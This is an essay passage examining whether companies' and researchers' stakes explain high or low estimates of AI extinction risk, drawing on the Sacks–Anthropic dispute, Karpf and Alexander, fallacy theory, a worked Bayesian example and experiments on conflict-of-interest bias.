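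AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes much the same argument about March 2023. Musk and others had called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives among them observed it. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. According to AlgorithmWatch, directing attention to the future allowed the companies to make present risks look small and claim that only they could control what they had made. It cites as a precedent the hyperloop, a system for moving people in capsules that Musk promoted in 2013.

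The timing of extinction warnings is weak evidence. Somebody has been trying to regulate AI in almost every month since ChatGPT appeared, so a warning will nearly always coincide with a dispute about something else. A better test would be whether newspapers and politicians give less attention to deepfakes or data centres when extinction is in the news. Another would be whether companies that warn of extinction say less about present harms than other companies do.

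Attention to one danger of AI may also increase attention to others. Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before fears of extinction reached the mainstream. People who already dislike a nearby data centre are unlikely to be reassured by hearing that its owner fears for humanity.

Lennard thinks speculating about what the executives really believe is a waste of time, since talk of high AI risk is convenient for them either way. Like Baum's argument about politicized scepticism, this argument is about how companies use an estimate rather than where it comes from.

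### Rules that keep rivals out

The accusation of regulatory capture is more specific, and its best-known version came from the White House. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's AI "czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay shared by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, in which Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

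The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei also disputed the accusation and aligned himself with Vice-President JD Vance. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

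A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. A firm with thousands of employees can hire lawyers and safety testers, while a start-up with ten people may have to give up. Developers of open models are especially vulnerable because they cannot recall a model after releasing it. A law that made them responsible for every later misuse could stop open releases without banning them. Andreessen uses the term "Bootleggers" for people who seek to profit from such rules, and their scheme works only if legislators are frightened enough of AI to act.

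This suspicion leads to more detailed predictions than any other about high estimates. A company that wants regulatory capture should support rules that mostly burden others and oppose those that would constrain its own work. This can be checked against lobbying records, but Sacks did not make that comparison in his post. He also had a stake in the issue, since venture capitalists invest in start-ups.

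People who worry about capture disagree about whether governments should regulate AI at all. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Matthew Petti's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

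Petti's complaint could be correct even if everyone who fears superintelligence is sincere and the risk is 10%, because a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. Some people would accept a more concentrated industry to reduce a risk of that size. Regulatory capture is a good reason to read a proposed rule closely and ask who pays for it.

### Attention, money and careers

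None of this explains why a professor or charity worker with nothing to sell would give a high estimate. Ng's third incentive might explain it, since alarm can bring such people invitations, grants and jobs. Greenwood's *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026) makes the point through satire. Greenwood describes a country that pays hardly anyone to study the risk of drones hitting passenger jets. Nearly all the money goes to new graduates and eccentric bloggers, who think deeply about superintelligent dogs that might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. These "Drone Safety Researchers" all believe that the dogs are a serious threat.

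The point about selection is fair. If funders pay people to study one danger, the field will fill up with people who believe in it, and their agreement will be weak evidence that the danger is real. But the joke works only because readers already know that dogs won't grow thumbs. An engineer who studies bird strikes also earns a living from a danger, and nobody concludes that birds are harmless to aircraft. The dispute is over whether the danger from AI is more like the imaginary one or the real one.

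Some accusers go further and say the warnings are a paid campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes accounts on X that attacked former employees and others who warned about AI after Coxon's resignation, accusing them of taking money to promote left-wing or globalist agendas, or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston agrees that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism, but he argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated do a lot to promote the accusation. The accusers may therefore have financial backing too.

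The charge that experts give high estimates to advance their careers is the hardest to refute. If independent academics share the companies' fears, a critic can always reply that academics like attention too. Testing the charge would require finding experts whose income and standing do not depend on the answer and seeing whether their estimates are lower.

### Karpf's variant

David Karpf, who writes about politics and technology, thinks people like Hubinger are sincere but should not be believed. *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) criticizes the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around online arguments about how to think more clearly. Karpf says that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to this community, that their careers, fortunes and romantic lives are tied to it, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He calls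 them ideologues with almost limitless resources and sees the marketing hype as a by-product of their warnings. He expected Coxon to have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.

The previous section described Bengio's suspicion that researchers could not bear to think their work was harmful. Karpf makes a similar charge about identity against the Rationalists, who he says could not accept that the danger they had organised their lives around was imaginary. If Karpf is right about how they reached their views, the agreement of a hundred Rationalists is little stronger evidence than the agreement of a few.

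However, a community can also form because its members found the same argument convincing. People who expect AI to kill everyone would presumably want to work together, and some of them would marry. The better test is whether people outside the group reach similar figures when they examine the arguments. Karpf's account fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, because both spent decades in mainstream neural-network research before they became alarmed.

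Karpf's and Sacks's accounts of the people who warn about AI risk can also hardly both be true of Anthropic. Karpf says that Rationalists consider themselves more gifted than everyone else and so do not want the government to regulate AI. At most, according to Karpf, they want wise industry leaders to draw up agreements for governments to adopt. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation.

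Karpf also does not think the warnings have to distract anybody. He says readers can use them as another argument for halting data centres, as long as they do not mistake the people issuing them for reliable allies. He wants to slow the industry down himself, but he does not expect superintelligence to kill anyone.

Other writers have made gentler versions of his argument. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, considers the people who run the leading companies too weird to be expected to behave reasonably. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames a myth that Silicon Valley spent years cultivating, in which brilliant men create things that the rest of us cannot understand. He thinks its promoters have been so successful that they now seem to believe it themselves.

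Ball objects less to the probabilities than to how journalists treat the people who supply them. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable, the presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is right that the presenter hardly questioned the claim. Someone who knows how to train a language model does not automatically know what a far more capable system would do to the world, which is a reason to discount LeCun's confidence as well as Hubinger's fear.

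### Scott Alexander's three arguments

The most direct reply to the charge came in October 2026 from Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Karpf would certainly count among the Rationalists. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture all "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

Alexander's first argument is that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who work there. If the warnings were made to serve the companies, they should be rarer among people who get nothing from them. Surveys can test this if they ask both groups the same question and the groups are otherwise similar. Alexander relies on a survey of researchers, most of them academics, and on well-known individuals such as Hinton and Bengio. He adds that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and is the only one of the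 three who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Some of Alexander's examples need qualification. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is a former insider. Alexander also quotes Bengio as saying he "regretted his life's work", which is even stronger than the BBC headline that Bengio disowned. More importantly, Alexander's argument does little to answer the version of the charge about attention and careers, which he leaves off his list of stories. Academics can want publicity, and some want grants for safety research.

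The second argument is that the company leaders who now give these warnings were giving them before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. The evidence is dated documents, such as the record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei took part. David Krueger, the AI researcher who thought his colleagues had dismissed the risk for cultural reasons, made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He called the idea of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, but allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

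If a document shows that someone held a belief before they owned shares, the shares were not its source, but they could have strengthened it since. Alexander himself says that the companies' warnings have recently become much more dire. A worry from 2013 does not explain why that happened in 2026, but improvements in AI might, and so might a stock-market listing.

Alexander's third argument is that if these corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". Whether he is right depends on how much the warnings help or hurt the companies through share prices, customers and laws. One possible harm was already visible in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence outright. A company that hoped for a convenient licensing scheme would not want its warnings to strengthen his case for a ban.

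Companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, so the foolishness of a plan is only moderate evidence that it didn't exist. The larger problem for Alexander's argument is that many of the critics don't allege a plot. Sacks does, and Ng says that a few entrepreneurs have frightened people on purpose. But Seymour, Serazio and Karpf accept that the warners may be sincere, and Lennard thinks their sincerity doesn't matter. To answer these critics, Alexander would have to show that the warnings don't sell AI or draw attention away from its present harms, whatever anyone intended.

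## What a motive can show about an estimate

Meta was paying LeCun when he called the danger preposterous, and Anthropic was about to sell shares when Hubinger put the risk above 10%. Even if the critics on both sides are right about these financial stakes, a reader still has to decide how far to believe either man. A motive matters a good deal when the reader has only someone's word for a number, and much less when the reader can check the reasoning behind it. Logic textbooks have often advised readers to ignore motives altogether, which is too strict.

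### Attacks on the source of a claim

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging an idea by its "irrelevant history", in the words of Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a president dismisses a senator's argument as "politically motivated". The senator may well have wanted to hurt the president, but that motive doesn't settle who was responsible for the crisis they were arguing about.

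In a circumstantial ad hominem, a critic points to someone's situation and says that their view rests on self-interest rather than good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies find that their pollution is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies could still be sound.

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who spent much of his career studying such attacks, thought some of them were reasonable. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, call an accusation of self-interest the "bias type" of ad hominem. In their example, a politician argues in a debate that force may be necessary to uphold international law. A journalist might reply that he is following his party's line, that his view will win him votes, or that he has just bought shares in an arms company. She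 might also say that no member of his party could judge the matter objectively. He could sell the shares, but nothing he could say would answer the remark about his party. Krabbe and Walton call that remark poisoning the well and reject it in any serious discussion. The claim that nobody paid by an AI company can be believed about AI risk is the same kind of remark.

Krabbe and Walton's main example is about acid rain. Wilma argues that reports of the problem are exaggerated and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a good contribution, especially if Wilma had not mentioned her position. She now has to show that her view has some other support, perhaps by citing an investigation by an independent agency. Bob would be wrong only if he thought his remark settled the question.

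Wilma would be just as open to attack if she had called acid rain a serious problem, because Bob could then ask why she works for a coal company. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser dilemma, after the man who pointed it out to them. Hubinger faces a similar dilemma. If he had called AI risk negligible, critics could have cited his salary. He put it above 10%, so they suspected marketing or asked why he works for a company that builds AI. A listener who would hold either answer against him is no longer treating his answers as evidence.

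Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, goes further than Walton. He argues that people who allege bias hardly ever mean it as proof that a view is wrong. In 2005 he heard a Canadian climate scientist, Howard Barker, tell an audience that people with much to lose from new policies were backing almost all criticism of climate predictions. When someone asked what the audience should conclude, Barker said that the critics were not interested in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such a remark is really a warning to examine the critics' arguments very carefully, and Barker agreed, but most audiences never hear this more modest version.

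### Testimony and argument

Lawyers routinely attack the credibility of witnesses, and few people would call it a fallacy. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* explains why, using the example of a witness who once cheated on her taxes. Her honesty matters because the jury has to decide whether to take her word. If she had given an argument instead, the jury could have assessed it without knowing anything about her. According to *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair's textbook treats personal attacks as a fallacy but makes an exception for appeals to expert opinion.

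Nobody knows how to calculate the probability of extinction from AI, so a reader who accepts Hinton's figure or LeCun's is relying mostly on that man's judgement, and it is fair to ask what might have swayed it. But readers can assess LeCun's argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate without knowing who pays him, by considering his example of orangutans and Russell's reply to this kind of argument.

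Most arguments also contain some testimony. LeCun's example of nuclear-powered cars is a real case of people abandoning a dangerous technology, but he chose it. A reader who knows about his stake has a reason to look for dangerous technologies that people built anyway. An argument may also be easy for a specialist to check but impossible for other readers, who then have to trust the speaker.

### A worked example

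This example and its numbers are invented. A reader thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be substantial or low. She asks an independent expert, who says "low" with probability 0.8 if the risk is low and 0.2 if it is substantial.

Out of 200 such conversations, 100 would take place in worlds where the risk is low and 100 in worlds where it is substantial. The expert would say "low" in 80 of the low-risk worlds and 20 of the substantial-risk worlds, or 100 times in all. The risk is substantial in 20 of those 100 cases, so a reader who hears "low" should lower her probability of substantial risk from 50% to 20%. By the same reasoning, a reader who hears "high" should raise it from 50% to 80%.

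Now suppose the expert has a stake in saying "low". He says it with probability 0.98 if the risk is low and 0.7 if it is substantial. Across 100 worlds of each kind, he says "low" 98 times when the risk is low and 70 times when it is substantial, or 168 times in total. The risk is substantial in 70 of those 168 worlds, or about 42%. He says "high" in only 32 worlds, and the risk is substantial in 30 of them, so a reader who hears "high" from him should put the probability of substantial risk at about 94%.

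An expert with an equally strong stake in "high" is his mirror image. The table shows where the reader ends up in each case.

| Who is speaking | Chance of substantial risk after "low" | Chance of substantial risk after "high" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent expert | 20% | 80% |
| Expert with a stake in "low" | 42% | 94% |
| Expert with a stake in "high" | 6% | 58% |

If a reader took the expert for independent and then learns that he has a stake in the answer "low", she should go back up from 20% to 42%, but not past 50%. His stake weakens his estimate as evidence, but it isn't evidence that the risk is substantial. People often miss this when they discover who funds an opponent, and end up more confident in their own view than they were before the opponent spoke.

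The exception is an expert who is more likely to say "low" when the risk is substantial than when it really is low. In that case, the reader should put the chance that the risk is substantial above 50%. This could happen if a company hired people to deny a danger only once it had found one, which is roughly what critics say tobacco companies did. Showing this would take evidence like an internal memo, not just a salary or a block of shares.

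Evidence from biased experts can also accumulate. If four people with a stake in "low" all say "low", and each has thought about it separately, the reader should end up at about 21%, nearly where one independent expert would have put her. Colleagues who discuss the question every day have not thought about it separately, so agreement across a whole company is much weaker evidence than one would expect from its headcount.

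Real cases are harder mainly because nobody knows the probabilities. A stake might raise the chance of a false "low" from 0.2 to 0.7, as in the example, or only to 0.25, in which case the reader could almost ignore it. Experiments in other fields give some idea of how strongly money influences expert judgement, but nobody has measured this effect for estimates of AI risk.

### Statements against interest

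An expert with a stake in low risk estimates is most useful on the rare occasions when he gives a high one, because his stake is a poor explanation for a statement that goes against his interests. LeCun's remark that language models were intrinsically unsafe, made while Meta was building them, is a modest example. Likewise, if the head of a charity that campaigns against AI said the danger was small, that would be much better evidence than the same statement from a chip maker.

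To apply this to a company's warning, a reader has to know whether the company benefits from high or low risk estimates. In the invented example, a reader who hears "high" should move to 94% if the speaker has a stake in "low", but only to 58% if the speaker has a stake in "high". LeCun thinks the warnings hurt AI companies, so he should find them strong evidence, though he plainly doesn't. Marcus thinks they bring in money, so he has good reason to give them little weight. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely to be right about the effect on companies should end up at 64% in the example, which is lower than if she had heard "high" from one independent expert.

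A company also has several interests. The same warning might attract investors, alarm customers and give a senator a reason to write a stricter law, so the company's overall interest depends on the combined effect. The speaker's own interest may differ from the employer's. For example, Hubinger's post could have hurt Anthropic's listing and still raised his standing among people who work on AI safety.

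An executive who has noticed that candour wins trust may concede that AI is dangerous in general and still sell the next model as usual. His admission is more credible if he gives something up, such as a product launch or a large contract.

### The same charge in both directions

Accusations of motive are easy to reverse. In one online discussion of why AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting events) had given different estimates in a survey, someone suggested motivated reasoning. Another commenter objected that such explanations are too easy to vary. One could just as well say that AI developers play down the risk to protect their profits and status, or replace AI with nuclear war or climate change and leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

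A longer exchange began with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work in the economy. Their essay attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that warns about superintelligence. The essay's main complaint is that the book offers no meaningful empirical evidence for the claim in its title.

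Commenters argued about motives after a reader reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 28 January 2026, Nick Laing wrote that the arguments were reasonable, but that he found it hard to read them in good faith given Mechanize's business model. Yarrow Bouchard replied the same day that this "cuts both ways". MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and they would probably lose that income if they announced that the risk was very low. Bouchard thought their financial motive might even be stronger than that of Mechanize's founders, who could easily move into safety work, because Yudkowsky and Soares had skills that were of little use elsewhere.

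The salaries are about right. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists 2024 pay of $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares. Yudkowsky's pay had more than tripled since 2022, when he earned $188,233 according to ProPublica's collection of the charity's filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

The filings fit the rest of Bouchard's argument less well. MIRI received $595,907 in donations in 2024, slightly less than Yudkowsky's salary and far less than the charity's total expenses of $6.5 million. Donations had been $25.8 million in 2021, according to ProPublica. MIRI was spending its savings, and its warnings were not bringing in much new money over those years. But the savings came from donors, and Yudkowsky's job still depended on an organisation whose purpose is to deal with this danger.

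Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, answered that these were not large sums in the AI industry. He said a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts on $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. He added that Matthew Barnett will probably be a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds. He also thought donations to MIRI might rise if it took a milder view, since that would be closer to what most people believe.

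Kwa makes the right comparison, because a person's stake is what they would lose by changing their mind, not what they earn now. If Yudkowsky could earn $600,000 elsewhere, his salary gives him little reason to stay alarmed. The commenters disagreed about whether he could. Barnett thought he could fairly easily, and called the idea that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views "very weak". Barnett found the charge more plausible against himself, because he stood to profit far more.

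In his defence, Barnett cited the hundreds of comments and posts in which he had argued against the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. This record is the same kind of evidence as Amodei's remarks from 2013, and it has the same limits. Another commenter, Nick K., pointed out that it counts against deliberate deception but not self-deception, because people will give up a lot to keep a consistent picture of themselves.

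Yudkowsky joined the thread on 2 February and said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. In the worked example's terms, the donor was trying to turn an expert with a stake into an independent one. Yudkowsky added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s, and had kept his job. But both times he had become more concerned about the danger, so the changes are weak evidence of what would happen if he became less worried. Money also could not make him wholly independent, because some circles see him as something of a prophet, as Vasco Grilo noted in the same thread.

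Bouchard brought up Yudkowsky's salary to show that people notice motives in their opponents and overlook them in their allies, not to accuse anyone. That is a good reply to Laing if he wanted to dismiss the essay because of who wrote it. It does not show that the two stakes are equal, and a possible billion dollars is much more than a good salary. Even if they were equal, they would only cancel out. In the invented example, a reader who hears "low" from someone with a stake in "low", and "high" from someone with an equal stake in "high", ends up back at exactly 50%. She then has to look at their arguments. Most commenters on the forum didn't do that, and a week into the discussion Bouchard complained that only one comment had dealt with the substance of the essay.

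### Patterns that would support each charge

Accusations of bias against individuals can rarely be tested, because nobody can see what Barnett or Yudkowsky would have believed in a different job. Groups are easier to study. If stakes push estimates up or down, estimates should differ between employers and shift when people change jobs, and the effect should also show in how companies behave.

| Where to look | If stakes push estimates down | If stakes push estimates up |
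| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers | Company staff give lower estimates than academics who know as much, and those with the most shares give the lowest | Company staff give higher estimates than such academics if warnings sell AI, and staff of safety charities do if warnings bring grants |
| Job changes | Estimates fall after people join an AI company, and rise after they leave and sell their shares | Estimates rise after people take jobs in AI safety, and fall after they leave the field |
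| Company conduct | Companies play down the danger most when a law threatens their products | Companies warn more before they raise money, and support only those rules that cost their rivals more |

The two charges lead to opposite expectations about company staff, so a good survey could count against one of them. A survey that found no difference would be harder to interpret, because stakes may have no effect, or shares may pull some estimates down about as much as the wish for publicity pulls others up. Making the survey anonymous helps against softened language but not against self-deception.

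Selection in hiring can produce a large gap between company and university estimates without biasing anyone's estimate. Suppose, in another invented case, that 50 researchers put the risk at 1% and 50 put it at 20%. AI companies hire 40 researchers from the first group and 10 from the second, and the rest stay at universities. The average estimate is then 4.8% in the companies and 16.2% in the universities. A newspaper could report that company researchers put the risk at less than a third of the level that academics do.

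Differences in knowledge can have the same effect. Company staff work with models that the public hasn't seen, which might make them more or less worried than academics. They may also have read less about AI safety. A survey can partly control for this by comparing people who have read the same literature. It could also include a question about a risk in which the employer has no stake, such as asteroids or engineered viruses. If company staff give lower estimates there as well, they are probably calmer about risk in general, and their shares probably have little to do with their low estimates of AI risk.

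Following the same person from one job to another removes some of these problems, because the person's temperament stays much the same. But people often change jobs because they have already changed their minds. If someone grows alarmed in March and resigns in June, anyone who hears about it only in June will think their estimate rose when they left. The dates therefore matter, because if the stake was responsible, the estimate should change after the job does. But a change after leaving may also have other causes, since the person may now feel free to say what they had thought for years, or AI may have improved in the meantime.

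Company conduct is ambiguous because a firm that honestly believes the risk is 10% will ask for safety rules, and so will a firm that wants to weaken its rivals. Conduct is more informative when belief and profit would lead to different decisions. A sincerely worried company should support a rule that makes AI safer even if the rule mostly hurts that company. If a company sincerely thinks the danger is negligible, it should oppose safety rules it considers pointless, even when they would mainly burden its competitors.

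## Experiments and records from other fields

In the invented example, a stake raised an expert's chance of wrongly saying "low" from 20% to 70%. Experiments have produced real figures for other subjects, including court awards, company values and jars of coins. Researchers assign the interests at random in these experiments, so selection cannot explain the results. Comparisons of scientists who work for industry with those who don't are closer to the AI debate, but scientists and employers choose each other, so selection could explain the differences.

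### Taking sides in a mock lawsuit

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people act out a Texas court case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed what the judge had awarded, earning a dollar if they came within $5,000. They then had half an hour to settle. The important step, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, was that some people learned their side before reading the testimony and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides from the start were less likely to settle, presumably because each person had read the testimony looking for reasons they should win.

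*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case with 98 business students. Among those who just read the file and negotiated, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than the defendants', a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. Of these pairs, 35% failed to settle. The researchers asked the other students to list the weaknesses in their own case first. Their gap was $4,676, and 4% of the pairs failed to settle.

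Warning people about the bias had not worked in an earlier study. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An AI researcher who reads about motivated reasoning may likewise think less of the other side without changing their own estimate. Writing down the best reasons to doubt that estimate seems more likely to help.

The effect may be smaller than these experiments suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. People who knew their side in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and the statistical analysis supported no effect more strongly than an effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless judged the replication a success. They also found that people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the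 whole drop in settlements. Taking a side probably biases how people read evidence, but the original figures are a poor guide to the size of that bias.

A plaintiff gains directly from winning, whereas most experts in the AI debate are closer to advocates or investigators. Spamann (2024) repeats a warning that being a party and being an advocate may trigger different psychological processes. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a study suggesting that investigators can be biased too. Participants investigated a case of cheating at a university, some for the university and some for the student. Their judgments leaned towards the side they were working for, even though the researchers had told them to be fair and objective.

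In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 American law students to a side. Prompts designed to counter the bias made the students' predictions less one-sided but did not change their views of what would be fair. This is mildly encouraging for AI risk, because the disputed estimates are predictions.

### Auditors and company valuations

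In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four biggest US accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors in the company group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the investor group. When the auditors worked out their own figures, the company group was again more generous, but that difference could have been due to chance.

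Eight percentage points is a small difference, but the auditors' stake was only described in a sentence, with no real client or fee at risk. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had failed to expose Enron's false accounts.

The second experiment measured what people privately believed. It put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information. The advisers first gave advice that both buyer and seller would see. Each adviser then gave the experimenter a private valuation, with a bonus for coming within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers'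 advisers at $9.8 million.

Some advisers earned more if their client got a better price, some hoped the client would reward them with future business, and some got a flat $9. These pay schemes made no significant difference to the private valuations. This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because there were only 56 advisers across six combinations of role and pay, and the sums were a few dollars. But people evidently don't need a financial stake to become biased, since in a third experiment all the advisers got the flat fee and the gap was still $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Getting to know the client first made no clear difference.

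The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, and 25% were right. In an earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues used the term "moral seduction" for the gradual version of this, in which professionals do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

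Moore and colleagues accept that the advisers may have kept their private valuations close to their public advice to appear consistent. If so, giving public advice caused some of the effect that seemed to come from the role. This explanation could apply to both LeCun and Hinton, who have been defending their estimates in public for years. It is also close to Ng's suggestion that people who warn about AI feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier warnings.

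There is some evidence on the regulation version of the charge too. George Loewenstein, who also worked on the lawsuit experiments, heard doctors object to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy and wondered whether their objections would sound ridiculous if the policy seemed to concern another profession. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that he and his colleagues found doctors biased when they assessed policies meant to regulate doctors, and that financial planners showed a similar but stronger pattern. AI developers may well judge AI laws in the same way. But the charge against low estimates requires that disliking regulation also change people's beliefs about risk, and a doctor can dislike a rule about gifts from drug companies without changing her view of whether a drug is safe.

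### When advisers disclose their interests

Readers usually know who employs LeCun or Hubinger. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins to test whether people can allow for an adviser's incentive when they know about it. The details are in Cain's dissertation, which has the same title. Of 147 students, some had to guess how much money was in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others examined the jars closely and advised the guessers. Guessers earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers. Other advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and some of their guessers received a note about this incentive, in large type under the advice.

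| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' estimates by $4, but the guessers corrected for less than $2.50 of that. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect the guesser to discount their advice, and because they feel less guilty once the guesser has been warned.

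The guesses in the table's last column were almost exactly right on average, but they were more spread out, so individual guesses were further off. Most people underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth by accident. Cain therefore ran a second study in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those who wanted high guesses suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose this and $255,394 when they had to. This time the people they advised discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

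Unlike the company advisers' private estimates, the coin advisers' hardly depended on their incentives, and the small differences could have been chance. Most of the coin advisers seem to have known roughly what the jar was worth and said something higher. A stake can therefore change what people say without changing what they believe. One possible reason is that the value of a jar of coins is less open to argument than a company's prospects after 30 minutes of review, which fits Kunda's point that people need a justification they could defend.

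Researchers disagree about whether disclosure usually backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, and that feedback, penalties or professional norms reduce the harm in some experiments. They argue, however, that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They found that compulsory disclosure could still make things worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

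The first number people hear can also influence their own estimates. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States. Each question included a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students were also told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. So a newspaper reader who decides to ignore LeCun's 0.01% because of his job, or Hubinger's 10% because of his, may still give an estimate closer to whichever figure they read first.

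### Toxicologists and their employers

The AI debate borrows the term "affiliation bias" from a survey of toxicologists, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992). The term means a systematic difference in risk judgments between experts with different kinds of employer. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report in a shorter version that 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon, answered the questions. Toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did.

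The most revealing question was whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if a study shows that it does in animals. Only 22% of the industry toxicologists agreed that we can, compared with 48.9% of the academics and 52.7% of the government employees. But the industry toxicologists had been slightly more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on people, so they lost confidence in the method when it produced an unwelcome result.

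In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues found the same pattern in Canada in 1993, though the gap between employers was smaller. The table shows the percentage of each group who agreed with the two statements. The figures for the public come from a separate survey of 1,506 Canadians.

| Group in Canada | Animals' reactions reliably predict humans' | If it causes cancer in animals, it will in humans |
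| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry toxicologists | 68.2% | 42.1% |
| Academic toxicologists | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Government toxicologists | 68.4% | 56.4% |
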